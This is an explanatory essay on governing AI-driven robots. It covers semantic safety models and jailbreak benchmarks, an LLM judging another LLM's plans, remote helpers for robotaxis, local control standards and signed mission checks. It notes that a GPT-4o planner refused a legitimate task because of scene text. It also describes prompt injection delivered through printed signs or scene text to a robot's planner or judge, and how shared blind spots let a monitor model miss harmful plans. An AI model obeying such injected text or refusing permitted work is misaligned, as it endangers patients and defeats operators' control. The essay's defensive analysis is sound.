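Google DeepMind adds judgment about meaning on top of ordinary safety systems. *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics*, its overview, compares semantic, physical and operational safety to slices of Swiss cheese, each able to block some hazards that the others miss. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes a model that reasons about safety before it acts and can call on lower-level systems such as collision avoidance.

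The company's researchers Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues introduced a harder version of the benchmark, ASIMOV-2.0, in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025). It adds video and questions about a particular robot's limits, such as whether a box is too heavy for it to lift. According to a summary of the results in *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing robots, none of the leading models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1, kept its rate of violations below 30% when it had to consider the robot's body, physics and images together. Newer models have since replaced these, and Google says its own do better.

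In July 2026, the company released Gemini Robotics ER 2, a model that plans a robot's work and calls on a second model to carry out the motions. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, calls it Google's safest robotics model so far. A new test, ASIMOV-Agentic, measures whether the planning model refuses unsafe actions, recognises impossible tasks and asks a person for help when it is uncertain. Asking for help matters most for false refusals, because a question to the pharmacist is less disruptive than a cancelled delivery. ER 2 can also stop the robot when someone comes too close. The robot resumes only when the area is clear, according to The Next Web's *Google's new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room*.

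Gemini Robotics 2.5 followed on 10 November, together with ASIMOV-Jailbreak, a public set of disguised unsafe orders. The reported scores, all from Google, don't agree:

| Report | Gemini Robotics ER 2 | Gemini 4 Argon, the new supervising model |
|---|---|---|
| Infobae | 82% | 99.5% |
| UA.News, citing Ars Technica | 73.5% | 98.8% |

Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz y publica una prueba* (2026) notes that nobody outside the company has verified its figures. UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils Gemini Robotics 2.5 for robots* reports that the set contains 1,500 prompts. By its percentages, about 400 of them would have got past the older model and 18 past the new one. Both pairs of scores show a large improvement in four months, but they don't measure how many safe orders Argon refuses, and a model that refused everything would score 100%.

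Infobae also reports that the new system checks the robot's reasoning while it acts. In Google's tests, safe completion of tasks rose by 33% near obstacles and 43% near people. Safe completion is a useful measure because a robot can't improve it by refusing to work. But the result is hard to judge without the starting rates, since a 33% rise could mean going from 30% to 40% or from 60% to 80%.

UA.News adds that Gemini Robotics 2.5 runs on cloud servers, so its judgment reaches the robot over the same network as the commands. Most of the published scores come from answers to questions, as *From bits to atoms* (2026) argues about earlier safety tests for language models. A real robot's action changes the scene, so the next decision may carry a different risk.

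### When one language model checks another

Critics object that a second language model may miss the same dangers as the first. In RoboGuard's tests, GPT-4o was both the planner and the root-of-trust model. If GPT-4o fails to identify a certain drug as dangerous in the wrong hands, it may plan to leave the drug by a patient's bed and then write no constraint against doing so.

Misconceptions shared by the planner and the judge can let many more harmful plans through. Suppose the planner proposes something harmful in two cases out of 100. If the judge misses 5% of these plans for reasons unrelated to the planner's mistakes, one harmful plan gets through in every 1,000 cases. If the judge shares half of the planner's misconceptions, and therefore misses at least half of the harmful plans, the figure rises to about one in 100. A judge from another company might share fewer misconceptions with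 the planner, although models trained on much the same text probably still have some in common.

The planner and the judge may also depend on the same camera, and a judge that sees the same blurred image as the planner can hardly correct the planner's mistake. RoboGuard's designers acknowledge that a badly compromised map would defeat it. An attacker could also exploit this dependence, for example by using text in the robot's surroundings to deliver a prompt injection to the judge.

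Supporters reply that judging is easier than planning. The judge has fixed instructions and a narrow question, and developers can keep the user's words out of its input. Sermanet and colleagues tested this on seven harmful driving commands from a model that attackers had compromised. A second model caught five with no special instructions, and all seven with step-by-step reasoning and a reminder that the situation was real. This is decent evidence that a second check helps, but because all seven commands were harmful, the test could not show whether the judge would also reject safe ones.

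Barez would rather not depend on the model's judgment at all. Like the control engineers, he recommends physical protections, such as an emergency brake and zones around people that a robot's arms can't enter. These protections don't solve the kettle problem, because a robot that is never allowed to reach towards a person can't pour that person's tea.

Some questions of meaning don't need a language model. Hospitals can catch many wrong medicines by comparing the barcode on the package with the prescription. A simple program does this the same way every time, and clever wording can't change its answer. Hospitals should run fixed checks like this first wherever they have the data. These checks will miss cases that nobody anticipated, such as a correct package that arrives while the nurse is away and a confused patient is standing at the desk. A language model has a reasonable chance of noticing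 that something is wrong there.

A sensible design would let such a model block a plan or ask about it, but never relax a motion limit or grant a permission. A model that judges badly could then delay deliveries, but it couldn't make the robot do anything the other checks forbid. *ARC* points out that even ASIMOV-Agentic doesn't address what a particular robot is authorized to do at a particular site, so that decision has to come from somewhere else.

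The delays are still a drawback. If the model queries one order in ten, a fleet that makes 500 deliveries a day will produce 50 questions a day. The hospital will need people who can answer quickly and who know enough about the situation to answer well.

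## The case for a remote human in charge

Fifty questions a day take less than an hour to answer at a minute each, but they come at unpredictable times, and few wards can spare someone to wait for them. A person at a desk elsewhere could answer questions from several hospitals. People who favour this arrangement accept that software can handle routine trips, but argue that unusual cases need human judgement and a person accountable for the decision, and that this person does not have to be in the building.

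Suppose the medicine robot finds a wet-floor sign in the middle of a corridor. Its scanner shows enough room to pass, but the robot can't tell whether the cleaners meant to close the corridor or only to warn people. A human looking through its camera would probably know within seconds. A separate question is whether that person should then steer the robot past the sign or just give it permission to go.

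### Grades of human control

Steering the robot is called teleoperation, and advising it is called remote assistance. Two other kinds of control fall between them. In shared control, the helper steers but software adjusts the motion, for example by slowing the robot near the sign. In supervisory control, an idea developed by the MIT engineer Thomas Sheridan, a person sets goals, monitors progress and intervenes when necessary while a computer controls the motion.

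| Grade | Who chooses the goal | Who chooses the motion | May the robot refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teleoperation | The helper | The helper | Only where on-board limits block a command |
| Shared control | The helper | The helper and the software together | In part, by changing the motion |
| Supervisory control | The helper | The robot, within the helper's plan | It can stop and report a problem, but the helper can usually take over |
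| Remote assistance | Whoever ordered the job | The robot | Yes |

Real systems mix these grades. A helper may advise a robot all day and take the controls once, so a hospital needs to know the most a helper can do and under what conditions.

### Robotaxis and driverless trucks

The best public information comes from companies that run driverless cars and trucks. In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven of them how they use remote helpers. He published all seven reply letters, including one from Aurora (2026), which makes driverless trucks. The table also includes delay figures that the companies gave later, taken from *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026). These figures cover only the time a message takes to travel one way.

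| Company | May a helper drive remotely? | Where helpers work | Training or shifts | One-way delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | No | Arizona, Michigan and two cities in the Philippines | A test for each type of request, repeated every six months | Median 150 ms from the US, 250 ms from abroad |
| Tesla | Yes, as a last resort | Austin and Palo Alto | Classroom and driving practice; about 7.5 hours of active work per shift | Not published |
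| Aurora | No | Coppell (Texas) and Pittsburgh | 12-hour shifts | Not published |
| May Mobility | No | Ann Arbor | Shifts of 7 hours 45 minutes, with a 10-minute break for every 75 minutes worked | 100–140 ms, 500 ms at worst |
| Motional | No | Las Vegas | About 60 days of training | 300 ms to the helper, 80 ms back |
| Nuro | No | United States | Length not published | 200 ms |
| Zoox | No | United States | Length not published | 333 ms at worst |

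Waymo's helpers respond to requests from the car and do not watch it continuously. They may check whether a car is clean or suggest a path round an obstacle, and the car can reject the suggestion. In one example from Waymo's letter, a car delayed taking a suggested route because a cyclist was about to cross it. Helpers answer in "a matter of seconds" on average, including thinking time, and the car keeps driving itself in the meantime.

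Tesla gives its helpers more authority. They can change a car's path, move it a short distance forwards or backwards, and give it a new destination. If nothing else works, they can drive it. Tesla told the senator that a helper can take over only at 2 mph or less and can then drive at up to 10 mph (4.5 m/s), nearly four times the medicine robot's top speed. This authority lets Tesla move a car out of a dangerous position without waiting for someone to reach it.

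The difference between the two companies is smaller than their descriptions suggest. Waymo has a tool for getting a stopped car off a fast road. A specially trained helper in the US can use it to prompt the car to creep forward at 2 mph with the steering at a fixed angle. As of February 2026, the company had used the tool only in training. The prompt is still advice by Waymo's definition, but the helper chooses most of the motion.

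Advice can also widen what a vehicle may do. May Mobility's helpers approve manoeuvres that could take the vehicle outside its "pre-approved driving behavior", so their answer works like permission. If a helper tells the medicine robot it may pass the wet-floor sign, the hospital should treat that answer as an authorisation for one corridor on one trip, and record who gave it.

Letting the car reject advice is the main protection against bad advice, and all seven companies rely on it. It failed when a Waymo car acted on wrong information from a remote helper and illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign out, a case that Markey's office cites from the US National Transportation Safety Board. A car can reject a path when its sensors detect a cyclist in the way, but it is much less able to reject a wrong answer to a question that its own software could not answer with confidence.

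Apart from Tesla, the companies insist that their software is always the driver and that remote helpers only advise. This design may be safer, but it leaves no helper clearly responsible for what the car does, which is a problem for anyone who wants a responsible human in charge. Records help establish who contributed what. Aurora, for example, links each recorded session to the helper's user ID.

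None of the seven companies would tell Markey how often their vehicles get help. Waymo argues that a raw count would be misleading because its cars resolve the vast majority of their questions before a helper answers. That is a fair objection to counting requests, but Waymo could publish how many answers changed what a car did.

Waymo's other figures at least put an upper limit on how much help the average ride gets. Waymo (2026) reported about 70 helpers on duty at any time, for 3,000 vehicles and over 400,000 rides a week. Seventy people on duty around the clock supply about 706,000 minutes a week, or less than two minutes per ride. The actual time spent helping must be lower, since helpers also wait for requests and do other checks. People therefore can't be guiding Waymo's cars through most of a typical trip, although a few trips could need far more help than the average.

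### A remote operator in the living room

The company 1X sells NEO, a humanoid robot for the home, for $20,000 or $499 a month. 1X's *NEO* advertises a "Scheduled Expert Mode", in which a company employee can "remotely supervise its actions" during chores the robot doesn't know. In practice, this is mostly teleoperation. Road to VR's *In-home Helper Robot ‘NEO’ Uses Remote VR Operators to Help with Chores* describes operators who wear virtual-reality headsets and control the robot at times its owner has scheduled.

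1X also says that NEO works autonomously by default. But its chief executive, Bernt Børnich, conceded that humans would do most of the work remotely at first, according to The Jerusalem Post. A buyer should probably expect a remote operator to control the robot regularly.

The owner has more control over access than a robotaxi passenger does. SMARTmania's Czech article *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid* describes how 1X employees in the United States operate the robot. The owner schedules each session and then has to admit the operator by voice or phone. Rings of light on the sides of the robot's head change colour while someone is connected. The operator sees the home through two wide-angle cameras in the robot's head, but 1X promises to blur people, and the owner can mark rooms as off limits.

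This arrangement limits command authority to a named place and a set time, and requires a person to grant it. Those are more limits than most hospital robots seem to have. But as SMARTmania points out, blurring a face doesn't hide the letters on the table, and a robot that may not enter the bathroom can't clean it. Blurring could also make the operator's work less safe, because it could hide signs of pain on someone's face. Børnich acknowledges that a security breach remains possible. If one happened, the owner's consent would not protect anything that depends on the breached software.

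A human operator doesn't make the robot skilful. In an early press trial with an operator in control throughout, NEO took more than a minute to fetch a bottle of water from the fridge and two minutes to fold one item of clothing, and it nearly fell while closing a dishwasher. Human judgement can make up for poor software only if the robot's body and cameras let the operator use that judgement.

1X also employs operators because it uses their sessions to train NEO's AI model. If this works, the need for operators should fall. An opinion piece in The Robot Report suggests that 1X instead sell NEO as a body for remote workers who clean homes and hotels or help in eldercare. That would let people do useful work at a distance, but each working robot would need its own operator, so it would not save labour as remote assistance does.

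### Telesurgery

In telesurgery, the surgeon at the console chooses every movement of the instruments. The robot filters out tremor and scales the surgeon's motions down, but it doesn't judge whether a cut is wise. In September 2001, surgeons in New York used such a system to remove the gallbladder of a patient in Strasbourg, where a surgical team stood by the operating table.

Each telesurgery patient needs a surgeon at the console and a full team at the bedside, because the distant surgeon can't change an instrument, press on a bleeding vessel or finish the operation by hand if the equipment fails. Waymo, by contrast, has about 43 cars for each helper on duty. Telesurgery adds staff to bring a rare skill to a patient who needs it. A hospital that hopes to reduce staffing with a remote helper should follow the robotaxi model instead, and check whether a delivery robot can wait as safely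 as a parked car.

### How many helpers a fleet needs

Suppose 1,000 robots each need one minute of help every two hours. The average number of busy helpers is

robots × minutes of help ÷ minutes between requests = 1,000 × 1 ÷ 120 ≈ 8.3

If all 1,000 robots ask within the same ten minutes, the work is the same but the time to do it is much shorter:

1,000 × 1 ÷ 10 = 100

So about eight helpers are busy on an average day, but the surge requires 100, and that is enough only if the requests are spread evenly over the ten minutes.

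Hiring exactly the average number doesn't work well even on a quiet day, because requests bunch up by chance. The table uses a standard queueing formula, which assumes requests arrive at random and calls vary in length around one minute. For the surge, the table assumes requests are evenly spread and take exactly one minute each.

| Helpers on duty | Average wait on an ordinary day | Average wait in the surge |
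|---|---|---|
| 9 | 68 seconds | 51 minutes |
| 10 | 18 seconds | 45 minutes |
| 12 | 3 seconds | 37 minutes |
| 50 | Almost none | 5 minutes |
| 100 | Almost none | None |

Three extra helpers nearly eliminate the ordinary wait but barely shorten the wait during a surge. A manager who looks only at ordinary waits would conclude that 12 helpers are enough. Keeping 100 on duty would solve the surge problem, but more than 90 of them would usually have nothing to do.

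Sharing helpers between cities or hospitals reduces the cost if demand peaks at different times at each site. It doesn't help when one event affects the whole fleet, such as a faulty software update. Within a single hospital, a fire alarm that closes every fire door could make all the robots ask for help in the same minute, when the staff have more urgent things to do.

### The San Francisco power cut

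On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco, and the traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but sometimes send a remote helper a request to confirm that it is safe to go.

According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars got through more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the outage caused a "concentrated spike" in requests for confirmation. The requests piled up, answers came late, and waiting cars added to the congestion. Waymo then paused service in the area, told its cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to depots in waves.

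City officials described the consequences at a hearing on 2 March 2026. SFCTA (2026), the county's transport authority, reports that over 1,500 Waymo cars stalled at junctions or in traffic lanes and that people had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. At least three cars hindered emergency services. One delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and others blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that Waymo had earlier told the state regulator there were only a "small number of instances" of obstruction.

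People who tried to reach Waymo also had to wait. The Voice of San Francisco reports that the city's emergency department made 31 calls to the company's hotline for first responders and that one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold. A California law set 1 July 2026 as the deadline for such hotlines to connect first responders to a person within 30 seconds.

The published numbers don't fully explain the delays. If 70 helpers had each answered one request every 30 seconds, they would have cleared 1,500 requests in about 11 minutes, though the figure of 70 dates from two months later. Cars may have sent another request at each dark junction, some helpers may not have had the right certification, and heavy traffic would have trapped cars that had already received an answer. Waymo declined to tell the hearing how long its cars obstructed traffic or how many helpers it has for each car on the road,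 so outsiders can't tell which of these factors mattered most.

Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving cars at Carnegie Mellon University, called the event an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars, Fortune (2025) reports. He seems right to blame management for the shortage of help, although the cars' software generated the requests. A commentary from Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, adds that some robotaxis blocked others. A helper who deals with one car at a time may tell it to go when the car in front has to move first. Clearing such a jam takes someone who can see the whole street, which is a point in favour of the fleet manager.

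Afterwards, Waymo gave its cars information about regional power cuts so that they can cross junctions where the traffic lights are out "more decisively". It also trained its hotline staff further, set up a system for handling the most urgent problems first, and improved its ability to add staff during a major incident. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that the company couldn't say how many extra people it had hired and wouldn't commit to feeding the city's "avoid the area" notices into its software.

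The software change matters most because it reduces the number of questions. Waymo said it had introduced the confirmations as a precaution in its early days and was now adapting them to a larger fleet. A human check that was sensible for a few cars had become a hazard for thousands, and part of the remedy was to let the cars decide more by themselves. That is probably the right choice at a dark junction if the cars handle it as well as the 7,000 crossings suggest, but it would be a poor choice for questions that the software often gets wrong.

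### Whether the human helps

Evidence on how much good remote helpers do is hard to find. Waymo claims 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers in the same areas over its first 127 million miles, but that figure covers the cars and helpers together. The best hint comes from Motional, where about 90% of remote sessions in 2022 were about getting past unusual stationary obstacles. By March 2026 that share was about 6%. Motional credits better software, and it also uses the helpers' corrected plans as training data. This suggests that people were useful for a problem the software couldn't yet handle well, but we can't tell from these percentages how many sessions there were or how often the helper was right.

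The case against relying on helpers to watch robots is stronger. In the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a clock-like dial for rare double jumps of its hand, and they missed noticeably more jumps after the first half hour. A helper who watches 20 hospital robots that almost never go wrong has much the same task. Waymo's approach of sending helpers short, specific questions avoids most of this problem, but it never involves a human when the robot is confidently wrong.

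A helper who joins in the middle of a problem also needs time to understand it. The medicine robot covers 6 metres in five seconds at full speed, so it can't rely on the helper to prevent a collision. It has to slow down or stop before requesting help, and it must be able to wait without causing harm. The car companies also assume that a helper may not respond in time. Aurora, for instance, requires that its trucks remain safe even if no helper ever answers. Network delay makes it even harder for a helper to drive the robot directly.

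The helper also sees less than someone in the corridor would. A camera may show the wet-floor sign but not the cleaner around the corner who is about to wave the robot back. In San Francisco, firefighters told the hearing that remote helpers sometimes couldn't move a stalled car even after someone got through to them, so first responders had to move it.

Remote assistance therefore seems well suited to questions that can wait, such as whether a corridor is open or which of two doors to use. It is much weaker as the last protection against harm. Before relying on it, a hospital could make every robot send a help request at once on a quiet night, and measure how long the last one waits and what it blocks.

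## The case for putting people on the spot first

Slow remote help for stalled robotaxis in San Francisco delayed the firefighters who had to move them and left people at the fire waiting longer. Some people conclude that whoever stands next to a robot should outrank everyone who commands it over a network. A nurse whose foot is under the medicine robot's wheel has more at stake than the fleet manager and knows more about the immediate danger.

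They also want robots to need the network as little as possible, because every outside service a robot depends on gives someone elsewhere a way to move or disable it.

### A single point of control

Factories have long followed a version of this principle. A worker who teaches an industrial robot a new motion may have to stand inside its fence while the motors have power, holding a control box called a teach pendant. A3's *New Thinking in Machinery Safeguarding Strategy* describes that pendant as the worker's primary safeguard. Even without a remote command, the robot can move unexpectedly. In certain positions the arm has an unlimited number of ways to make its next move, and its joints may swing faster than the slow-speed limit even though the tool stays still. A worker watching for that can't also watch for a colleague in another room starting the production program.

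The 2011 edition of ISO 10218, the international safety standard for industrial robots, set a rule called the single point of control. While a pendant controls a robot, no other source may start the robot's motion or change the selection of local control. If a remote sender could change that selection, it could switch the robot back to automatic and then start it.

The rule is about starting because a robot that starts unexpectedly gives people little time to react. If someone is kneeling 25 cm in front of the medicine robot to free a wheel and the robot accelerates at 0.5 m/s², it reaches them in one second.

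The current edition, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), keeps the rule and lists it among the safety functions. A draft, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for robot systems in an industrial environment* (2020), had put it under ordinary controls. The change probably matters because the standard sets requirements for how safety functions perform and for detecting their faults, so a lock in the ordinary control software may no longer be enough.

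The second part of the ISO standard covers complete installations. It has one clause on the single point of control, another on local and remote control, and a third on both in groups of machines. IDEC, a maker of safety switches, counts the third clause among the 2025 additions. A table in the Slovak edition (ÚNMS SR, 2025) links the single point of control to a general requirement for machinery headed "Starting".

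None of this binds the medicine robot, because the ISO standard excludes healthcare robots, consumer products and service robots that the public can reach. It also assumes that everyone near the machine is a working adult. The standard with the clearest rule for protecting people therefore doesn't cover those most likely to be surprised by a robot, such as patients and visitors.

### How makers enforce it

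ABB's *Control Station Write Access* describes a software version in which a remote station has to log in, register and request write access before it can start motion, change a program or alter the safety settings. Write access covers the whole controller, and the station must release it afterwards. Only one station can be in command at a time, but it can be a long way from the robot, so a hospital also needs the rule to favour the person nearby.

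Hardware can do that more convincingly. Yaskawa Motoman sells an optional second pendant, and according to its *MLX300 MLX Pendant with EtherNet IP Safe Reduced Hardware Option*, the usual connection kit fits only after someone has removed the robot's own pendant. If there is only one socket, two people can't hold live pendants at once. But the kit isn't needed when the safety signals travel over a suitable network, and the plant must then presumably rely on configuration to keep the second pendant out.

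An older manual for Denso robots, ManualsLib's *"Single point of control" function*, describes a mode in which the pendant can start a program but an external device can't. The pendant also can't switch between internal and external control in this mode, so a worker can't give the network control of the robot by pressing the wrong button.

The choice of mode needs protection too. ANSI, the US standards body, explains that the 2025 edition calls for a selector, such as a key switch, that locks in each position and allows only one mode at a time. Access codes are an accepted alternative. A key seems better for a hospital because a nurse can pocket it while she frees the robot, whereas several people may know a code.

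VDA 5050's manual mode comes close to this, but it relies on the fleet manager to stop sending orders. The single point of control has to hold even when the fleet manager misbehaves, so the robot itself should refuse to start.

Someone may also take local control and then walk away, leaving the medicine in the corridor. Giving control back to the network after five minutes would be dangerous, because the person might still be under the robot. It is safer to alert the ward and keep the robot still until somebody has checked.

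### Moving the AI model onto the robot

A key switch protects a nurse only while she is using it. The rest of the time, the robot acts on plans it receives over a network, unless its AI model runs on board.

Robots can now run quite capable models on board. *Helix* (2025), from the American humanoid maker Figure, describes a model made of two networks that both run on the robot's own processors. The larger network interprets the scene and the spoken request seven to nine times a second, and the smaller one turns the result into motions 200 times a second. At the medicine robot's speed of 1.2 m/s, the larger network would update every 13 to 17 cm and the smaller one every 6 mm, with no wireless delay. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device brings AI to local robotic devices* (2025) introduced a model that also works without a data network. Developers can adapt it to a new task with 50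 to 100 demonstrations.

An on-board model removes the distant planner from the command path, so nobody can alter the plan on its way to the robot, and an outage at a data centre doesn't leave the robot without one. Most of the other connections remain:

| Connection | Does the robot need it to move? | What someone at the other end can do |
|---|---|---|
| Live planning in the cloud | No, if the model is on board | Nothing during a trip |
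| Job orders | Only to learn of new jobs | Choose the destination |
| Software updates | No | Replace the model, or the limits on it |
| User account | Depends on the maker | Lock the owner out |
| Telemetry (automatic reports to the maker) | It shouldn't | Learn where the robot is and what it is doing |

*Introducing Figure 03* (2025) advertises a fast wireless link through which Figure's robots can upload terabytes of training data. The robot may choose its motions on board, but the company still influences them because it uses that data to make the model that will choose them later.

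Moving the model onto the robot can also remove a protection. In its 2025 announcement, Google DeepMind said it used its cloud-based Live API to judge the meaning of requests. A hospital that cut the connection to protect its robot from remote commands might lose that check and need a replacement on board.

The alternative can be worse, as owners of Moxie found out. (Moxie was a talking robot for children, unrelated to the hospital robot Moxi.) Its conversation depended on a cloud service, and in December 2024 its maker, Embodied, told customers that it was closing and that the robot would soon stop working. The owners depended on a company that had run out of money, and nobody had attacked the robots or sent them a bad command. Embodied later offered owners a way to run the service on their own computers.

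### When the maker switches a robot off

A maker may also disable a robot on purpose. In *The Day My Smart Vacuum Turned Against Me* (2025), the engineer Harishankar Narayanan describes noticing that his iLife A11 vacuum was constantly sending data to its manufacturer. He blocked the servers that received the data but left the update servers reachable. The vacuum worked for a while and then wouldn't turn on. A service centre found nothing wrong and sent it back. It ran for a few days at home and stopped working again, and this kept happening until the warranty expired.

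Narayanan then took the vacuum apart. He reports that it had software that let the maker run commands on it, and that its log contained a remote command from the time it stopped. The command had changed a start-up script. He reversed the change, and the vacuum worked again without the maker's servers.

All of this rests on the owner's account. The repair is fairly good evidence that the altered script kept the vacuum from starting. It is weaker evidence of a motive, because a log entry can't show whether an employee decided to punish him or an automatic process mishandled a device that had stopped reporting. Either way, he lost the use of the robot after withdrawing the maker's access to his data, and that kind of dependence would worry a hospital.

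Remote disabling also has legitimate uses. CNN (2022) reported that Russian troops took farm machinery from a John Deere dealership in Melitopol, Ukraine, and shipped some of it to Chechnya, where it turned out to have been locked remotely. Few people would object to that use. A hospital might want the same protection against theft for its robots, but the hospital should then control the lock, or at least have to agree before the maker uses it. The lock should also take effect only after the robot has stopped somewhere harmless.

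### Status reports that nobody mentioned

Owners can't object to a connection they don't know about. In *Cybersecurity AI: Humanoid Robots as Attack Vectors*, Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre (2025) found that a Unitree G1 humanoid sent sensor readings and the status of its internal services to two servers abroad every five minutes, without telling the operator or asking for consent. They argue that this breaks European data protection law, though that is their own reading and not a regulator's finding.

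Other researchers can check the traffic on another G1, so the finding depends less on trust than Narayanan's story does. But it comes from one team, whose lead researcher founded Alias Robotics, a company that sells robot security. The finding also doesn't show that anyone misused the data. Regular status reports help a maker find a failing motor before it breaks, and most hospitals would probably agree to them if asked.

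Telemetry can't move a robot, but over time it may show when a ward is busy and when a corridor is empty. A robot that sends data without being asked also has an open connection that its owner isn't monitoring. Unitree said in September 2025 that it had fixed most of the security and network problems users had found and would deliver the fixes in updates. Owners who had disconnected their robots because of the audit would have had to reconnect them or find another way to install the fixes.

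### Limits on foreign suppliers

Governments worry about the same powers in the hands of companies that a foreign state can pressure. The measures so far mostly deal with cars and drones:

| Measure | What it limits | Status |
|---|---|---|
| US rule on connected vehicles | Chinese and Russian driving software and connectivity equipment in passenger cars | Adopted January 2025; covers software from model year 2027 and hardware from 2030 |
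| US communications regulator's decision on drones | Approval of new foreign-made models | Adopted December 2025 |
| US Commerce Department inquiry | Imports of robots and industrial machinery | Opened September 2025 |
| Lithuanian energy law | Remote access from China to larger solar, wind and battery plants | Adopted November 2024 |

Humanoids have had political attention as well. In May 2025, members of a US House committee on China asked the government to investigate Unitree.

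DJI, the Chinese company that dominates the drone market, responded to the December decision by saying that concerns about its data security had no basis in evidence and reflected protectionism. The protectionism charge has some force, because the decision covers drones from every foreign country, including allies. The decision also allows already approved models to stay on sale, with whatever connections they have.

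Bans by country of origin are a crude way to protect people near a robot. They may reduce the serious risk that a hostile government disables a whole fleet, but they don't limit a domestic maker, which can have the same power to disable a robot or collect its data. Lithuania's law covers power plants, but it seems a better model for robots because it restricts remote access and lets the owner keep the equipment.

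### Four rights instead of one

The nurse beside the robot may be wrong. She might push it out of her way into a lift doorway, not knowing that a patient on a trolley needs the lift. A visitor might steer it away to steal its medicine. Even harmless mischief adds up. If 200 people pass each robot in a day and one in 1,000 stops it for fun, a fleet of 20 robots would average four needless stops a day.

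Security engineers object to keeping robots off the network, because offline robots can't receive software fixes remotely. If technicians carry updates to them once a month, fixes arrive about 15 days late on average. An offline robot is harder to attack from far away, but a visitor with a laptop may still reach it over Bluetooth.

Both objections are strongest against giving one party complete control. A hospital could separate the rights:

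| Right | Who holds it | What it doesn't include |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | Anyone nearby | Moving the robot or opening its drawer |
| Direct | The fleet manager, or a member of staff who has taken local control | Lifting speed limits or installing software |
| Update | The maker and the hospital together | Starting motion, or installing anything during a trip |
| Observe | The hospital, which decides what the maker receives | Sending any command |

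The mischievous visitor can then delay a delivery but can't take the medicine. The mistaken nurse can still block the lift with the robot, although she can only move it at a crawl if the key allows nothing faster. While she holds the key, her commands override the fleet manager's but not the robot's own limits, which would still stop it from hitting the person behind her.

The robots could get software fixes from a server inside the hospital. The hospital would download each signed update, try it on one robot for a day and then release it to the others. This would cut the delay from about 15 days to about one, and the robots would never have to contact the maker. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, whose main duties apply from December 2027, gives owners some of this control. It favours automatic security updates as the default but requires a way to opt out or postpone them.

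Separate rights would also have helped Narayanan. Blocking the telemetry would have ended the maker's right to observe and left the vacuum running. But separate rights work only if the maker can't install software without someone else's approval, since an update could undo them. A large hospital can employ someone to test and approve updates, but a small clinic with two robots probably can't, and will end up trusting either the maker or an outside company that it pays to check the maker's work.

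## Whether a physically safe command is good enough

Engineers agree that the medicine robot should avoid hitting people, but they disagree about whether that is enough. A control engineer can reasonably argue that keeping the robot's speed and distance within limits deals with the worst danger, and that nurses can correct an occasional wrong delivery. A security engineer would reply that a patient who misses a dose may also be harmed, and that limits on speed and distance don't ensure the package reaches the right desk.

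Whether a command is safe and whether its sender may give it are separate questions, so there are four combinations:

| | Authorised | Not authorised |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | The robot takes the medicine to Station 101 along a clear corridor | It takes the medicine to Station 103 along an equally clear corridor |
| Unsafe | It drives towards Station 101 at 1.2 m/s with a linen trolley 0.8 m ahead | A visitor with a borrowed login sends it through a crowded day room at full speed |

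Authorised commands can be unsafe even without an attacker. In *LEASH*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested six recent AI models as robot planners, using harmless props on the real robot. When asked to put a phone in a bowl, Claude Opus 5.5 did so even though the bowl held water. GPT-6 Astra carried a cup of milk over a power strip while moving it to a basket. Checking who sent the commands would not have stopped either one.

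The dispute is mostly about commands that are safe but unauthorised. Suppose the pharmacy orders a delivery to Station 103 on Monday and to Station 101 on Tuesday. Driving to Station 103 on Tuesday would be wrong, although the robot, package and corridor are the same as on Monday. No scanner can detect the error, because only the order has changed. A semantic guardrail such as RoboGuard would also miss it unless someone gave it the order, since a nurse station is a sensible place to take medicine. *From Prompt to Physical Actuation* (2026), a study of how robots run by language models can fail under attack, lists actions beyond the mission's scope as a separate fault from unsafe manoeuvres.

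### The sign at Station 101

Chepuri and Srivastava build their design, AuthGuard-R, around the switch from Station 101 to Station 103. The planner makes the switch because the robot's camera picks up a printed notice that Station 101 is closed and all packages should go to Station 103. The notice may be genuine, out of date or a trick.

AuthGuard-R prevents the switch by fixing the robot's authority before it leaves. Software turns the pharmacist's request into a structured mission, which the pharmacist confirms and signs. The mission specifies one robot and lists the order's limits on the package, places, actions and time in separate fields that a program can check.

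The mission can also specify numerical limits, conditions such as a low battery, and how many people must approve a risky action. An AI model may help fill in these fields, but a fixed program checks them before anyone signs. A request to bring "the package" to "the office" fails this check until the pharmacist says which package and which office.

During the trip, other software converts each step of the plan into the same kind of fields, and the mission check compares them with the signed version. If a field is missing or ambiguous, the robot must reject the step or ask for clarification. The check also tracks what has already happened, so an action that was allowed before the delivery may be forbidden afterwards.

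AuthGuard-R also records where each value came from. The planner may learn from camera text that a station is closed, but that text can't change the destination, whether or not it is true. Retrieved documents and the planner's own output can't change the mission either. Only an authorised person can do that, by signing a new one.

A simple comparison would be enough to check the destination. The plan's destination is Station 103 and the mission's is Station 101, so the check rejects the plan wherever "103" came from. Provenance matters more for details that the mission doesn't specify, such as which nurse may receive the package.

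A robot shouldn't ignore signs altogether. *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026) describes a robot arm with a GPT-4o planner that was supposed to box a toy rabbit. The planner ignored a handwritten warning that the paint was wet. In another test, it refused a legitimate task because a nearby artwork contained the words "stop look around". A provenance rule lets the robot treat such text as a reason to pause or ask, so a false warning can still delay the delivery but can't send the medicine elsewhere.

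### Two checks, both of which must accept

The mission check works alongside a separate safety check, such as a safety filter, under a simple rule:

run an action only if the mission check accepts it and the safety check accepts it

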